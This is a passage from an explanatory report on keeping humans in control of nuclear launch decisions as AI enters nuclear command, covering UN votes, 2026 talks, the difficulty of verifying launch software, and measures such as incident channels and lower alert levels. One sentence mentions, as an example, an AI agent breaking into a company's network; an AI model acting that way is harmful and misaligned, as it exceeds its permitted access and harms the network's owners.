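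India told the committee that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), India abstained on the resolution because states still disagree about the concepts, and because AI might improve nuclear command, control and communications and should not be stigmatised as a whole. Israel and North Korea explained their votes on other nuclear resolutions on 30 October 2025, but neither mentioned this one.

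The table compares the commitments. None of them is legally binding.

| Commitment | Fixed-rule trigger, switched on in advance | AI that merges warning data | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Forbidden, on a natural reading | Allowed under human control | Restated in October 2025 |
| First US declaration, February 2023 | The same | The same | Nuclear clause dropped in November 2023 |
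| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Not covered | Both governments published the wording |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Unclear, since switching it on may count as involvement | Probably not covered | No joint text published |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Contrary to the demand for human control | Allowed under human control and oversight | A recommendation that six nuclear-armed states opposed |

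### Talks in 2026

The companion resolution led to a meeting on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first under UN auspices. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the United States did not attend. Most of the discussion was about conventional war, but some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

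The 2026 NPT review conference was another chance to put the promise in an agreed document. It ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press (2026), so nothing its members said about AI in nuclear command became a joint commitment. Even an agreed text would not have covered India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

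Resolution 80/23 put the same subject on the General Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. India returned to it on 19 October, repeating that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). By early December there seemed to be no public report of a vote on a follow-up resolution. The press covers few committee votes, and an agenda item does not require a resolution, so the UN's voting records are the place to check whether a vote took place.

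### Why software is hard to verify

Nuclear arms treaties have mostly limited things that outsiders can count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and each could also count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. Launch software is harder to check because a state can replace a program within minutes and restore the old one after an inspection, while it cannot build or hide a silo in the time it takes an inspector to arrive. Satellite images of the command post would not show the software change.

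Intelligence agencies can see what software does in a test without learning whether a person is in control. In November 1984, for example, American intelligence tracked the flights in a Soviet exercise but could not tell from them whether an officer or a circuit had sent the order.

An inspector who wanted to confirm that a state has no automated launch would have to establish three things:

1. The program that the state presents cannot launch weapons without a person's order.
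2. That program is the one actually installed.
3. No other program or device can send the order.

Engineers know how to do much of the work for the first two. An independent team can analyse the code, as the US Air Force requires for its own critical software. The team can then calculate the code's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the hash of the installed copy. The third would require searching the whole command network, because a trigger could be a few lines of code in a box connected to some sensors.

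Inspectors are less likely to find an automatic trigger that is connected only briefly. Suppose a state connects one for only four days a year, during crises, and removes it afterwards. If inspectors came on 18 random days a year and always recognised the trigger when it was there, they would have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − (1 − 4/365)¹⁸). The real chance would be lower, since few states would admit foreign inspectors to a command post during a crisis.

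States also have good reasons for secrecy. An inspector who learned how the software recognises an attack would know how to fake or hide one. An inspector who also learned which links carry the launch order could help plan a decapitation strike, and that risk might give the inspected state a stronger motive to automate. The Observer Research Foundation reports that states without nuclear weapons see a danger in the secrecy too, because mistrust grows if nobody can verify how much AI a rival has added.

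A promise not to automate nuclear launch needs less checking than a limit on missiles, because secretly breaking it endangers the state that does so. Secret missiles may give a state an advantage, but a secret automatic trigger could start a war by mistake and can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. This argument is fairly reassuring about states with submarines that can survive a first strike. It is less so about a leader who fears a strike on the country's leadership, because a secret trigger would still let him retaliate after his death.

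### What states can do without inspections

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Several such safeguards do not require a state to reveal its software. The objections in the table are partly inferred from what states have said or done on related subjects.

| Measure | What a rival would learn | Who would probably object |
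|---|---|---|
| Internal fail-safe review | Nothing, unless the state publishes a summary | Nobody to the review itself; most nuclear states to publishing details |
| Exchange on procedures | How a state says it confirms warnings and keeps people in control | China, and Russia if the talks are separate from wider ones on strategic stability |
| Incident channel | That something went wrong, and the other side's explanation | Few states in principle, but any of them might stay silent about an embarrassing fault |
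| Longer decision time | Little, because war plans and submarine patrols are secret | States that rely on silos: the United States, Russia and increasingly China |
| Lower alert level | Some physical changes that satellites or visitors could see | The United States, Russia, Britain and France |

In an internal fail-safe review, a state looks for ways its own weapons could be launched by mistake or without authority. The United States completed one in 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and it reportedly led the Navy to add coded locks to its missile submarines. Congress ordered another in 2021 that was to include cyber threats. A review of launch software could replay past false alarms and work through the loss of each communication link on paper, as earlier sections describe. Such a review lowers the risk even if rivals never learn of it, so it does not require trust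 between states.

Exchanges on procedures could start with Russia's complaint about definitions. In 2015 the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) published a joint glossary of nuclear terms. These states could add an entry on human control that specifies whether switching a system on in advance counts as human control. They could also say whether they require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, and whether a model's output may count as one of the two.

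A state could lie in such an exchange, but its rivals could check its answers against their own intelligence and its earlier statements. China is the most likely to refuse. In the October 2025 committee debates, it objected to language on nuclear transparency in a Japanese resolution. Trump has also ruled out sharing much about AI with China. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

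At the same summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and a dialogue on AI is to follow in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. It isn't clear whether an American officer could use the AI channel to ask about a suspicious warning, or whether it is for other problems, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network.

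In 1995, advance notice of a Norwegian rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews. A channel between foreign ministries might fail in the same way, so it needs a link to the people who assess warnings, and both sides should practise using it. The state at fault also has to report the accident. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it promptly.

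Even a prompt message that a launch was an accident is weak evidence, because a state that was attacking would say the same. Messages sent in advance are more useful because, if a state announces a test's time, launch site and flight path, the other side can use its sensors to check whether the missile follows that path.

Longer decision times would help people catch false alarms whatever software they use. Under the central assumption in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's model, about 1.4 per cent of alarms are still unresolved after 15 minutes and only 0.02 per cent after 30. The second figure is less reliable because some faults would be hard to diagnose quickly. A state could lengthen decision times by giving up launch on warning or by keeping its missile submarines far from a rival's coast. It would struggle to prove that it had done either, because revealing the submarines' positions would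 expose them to attack and other states could not see a change in its war plans.

Lowering the alert level means adding a physical delay before missiles can be launched, for instance by storing warheads separately or piling heavy material on silo lids. It is the only one of these measures that does not require verifying software. If crews need hours to prepare a missile, neither a false alarm nor a faulty program can launch it within minutes. A satellite might be able to confirm that the material is still on the lids.

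India has promoted lowering the alert level of nuclear forces in a yearly UN resolution since 1998, which the United States, Britain and France have usually opposed. Their main objection is that states would hurry to restore their readiness in a crisis. A rival could mistake this for preparation to attack, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. Missiles in silos would also be more vulnerable to a surprise attack if they were on lower alert.

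The objection is strongest for missiles in silos and weaker for submarines, which do not have to fire quickly to survive. Britain unilaterally announced in 1998 that its missile submarines would normally need several days' notice to fire. Outsiders cannot confirm that the submarines follow this policy, and Britain could reverse it without telling anyone.
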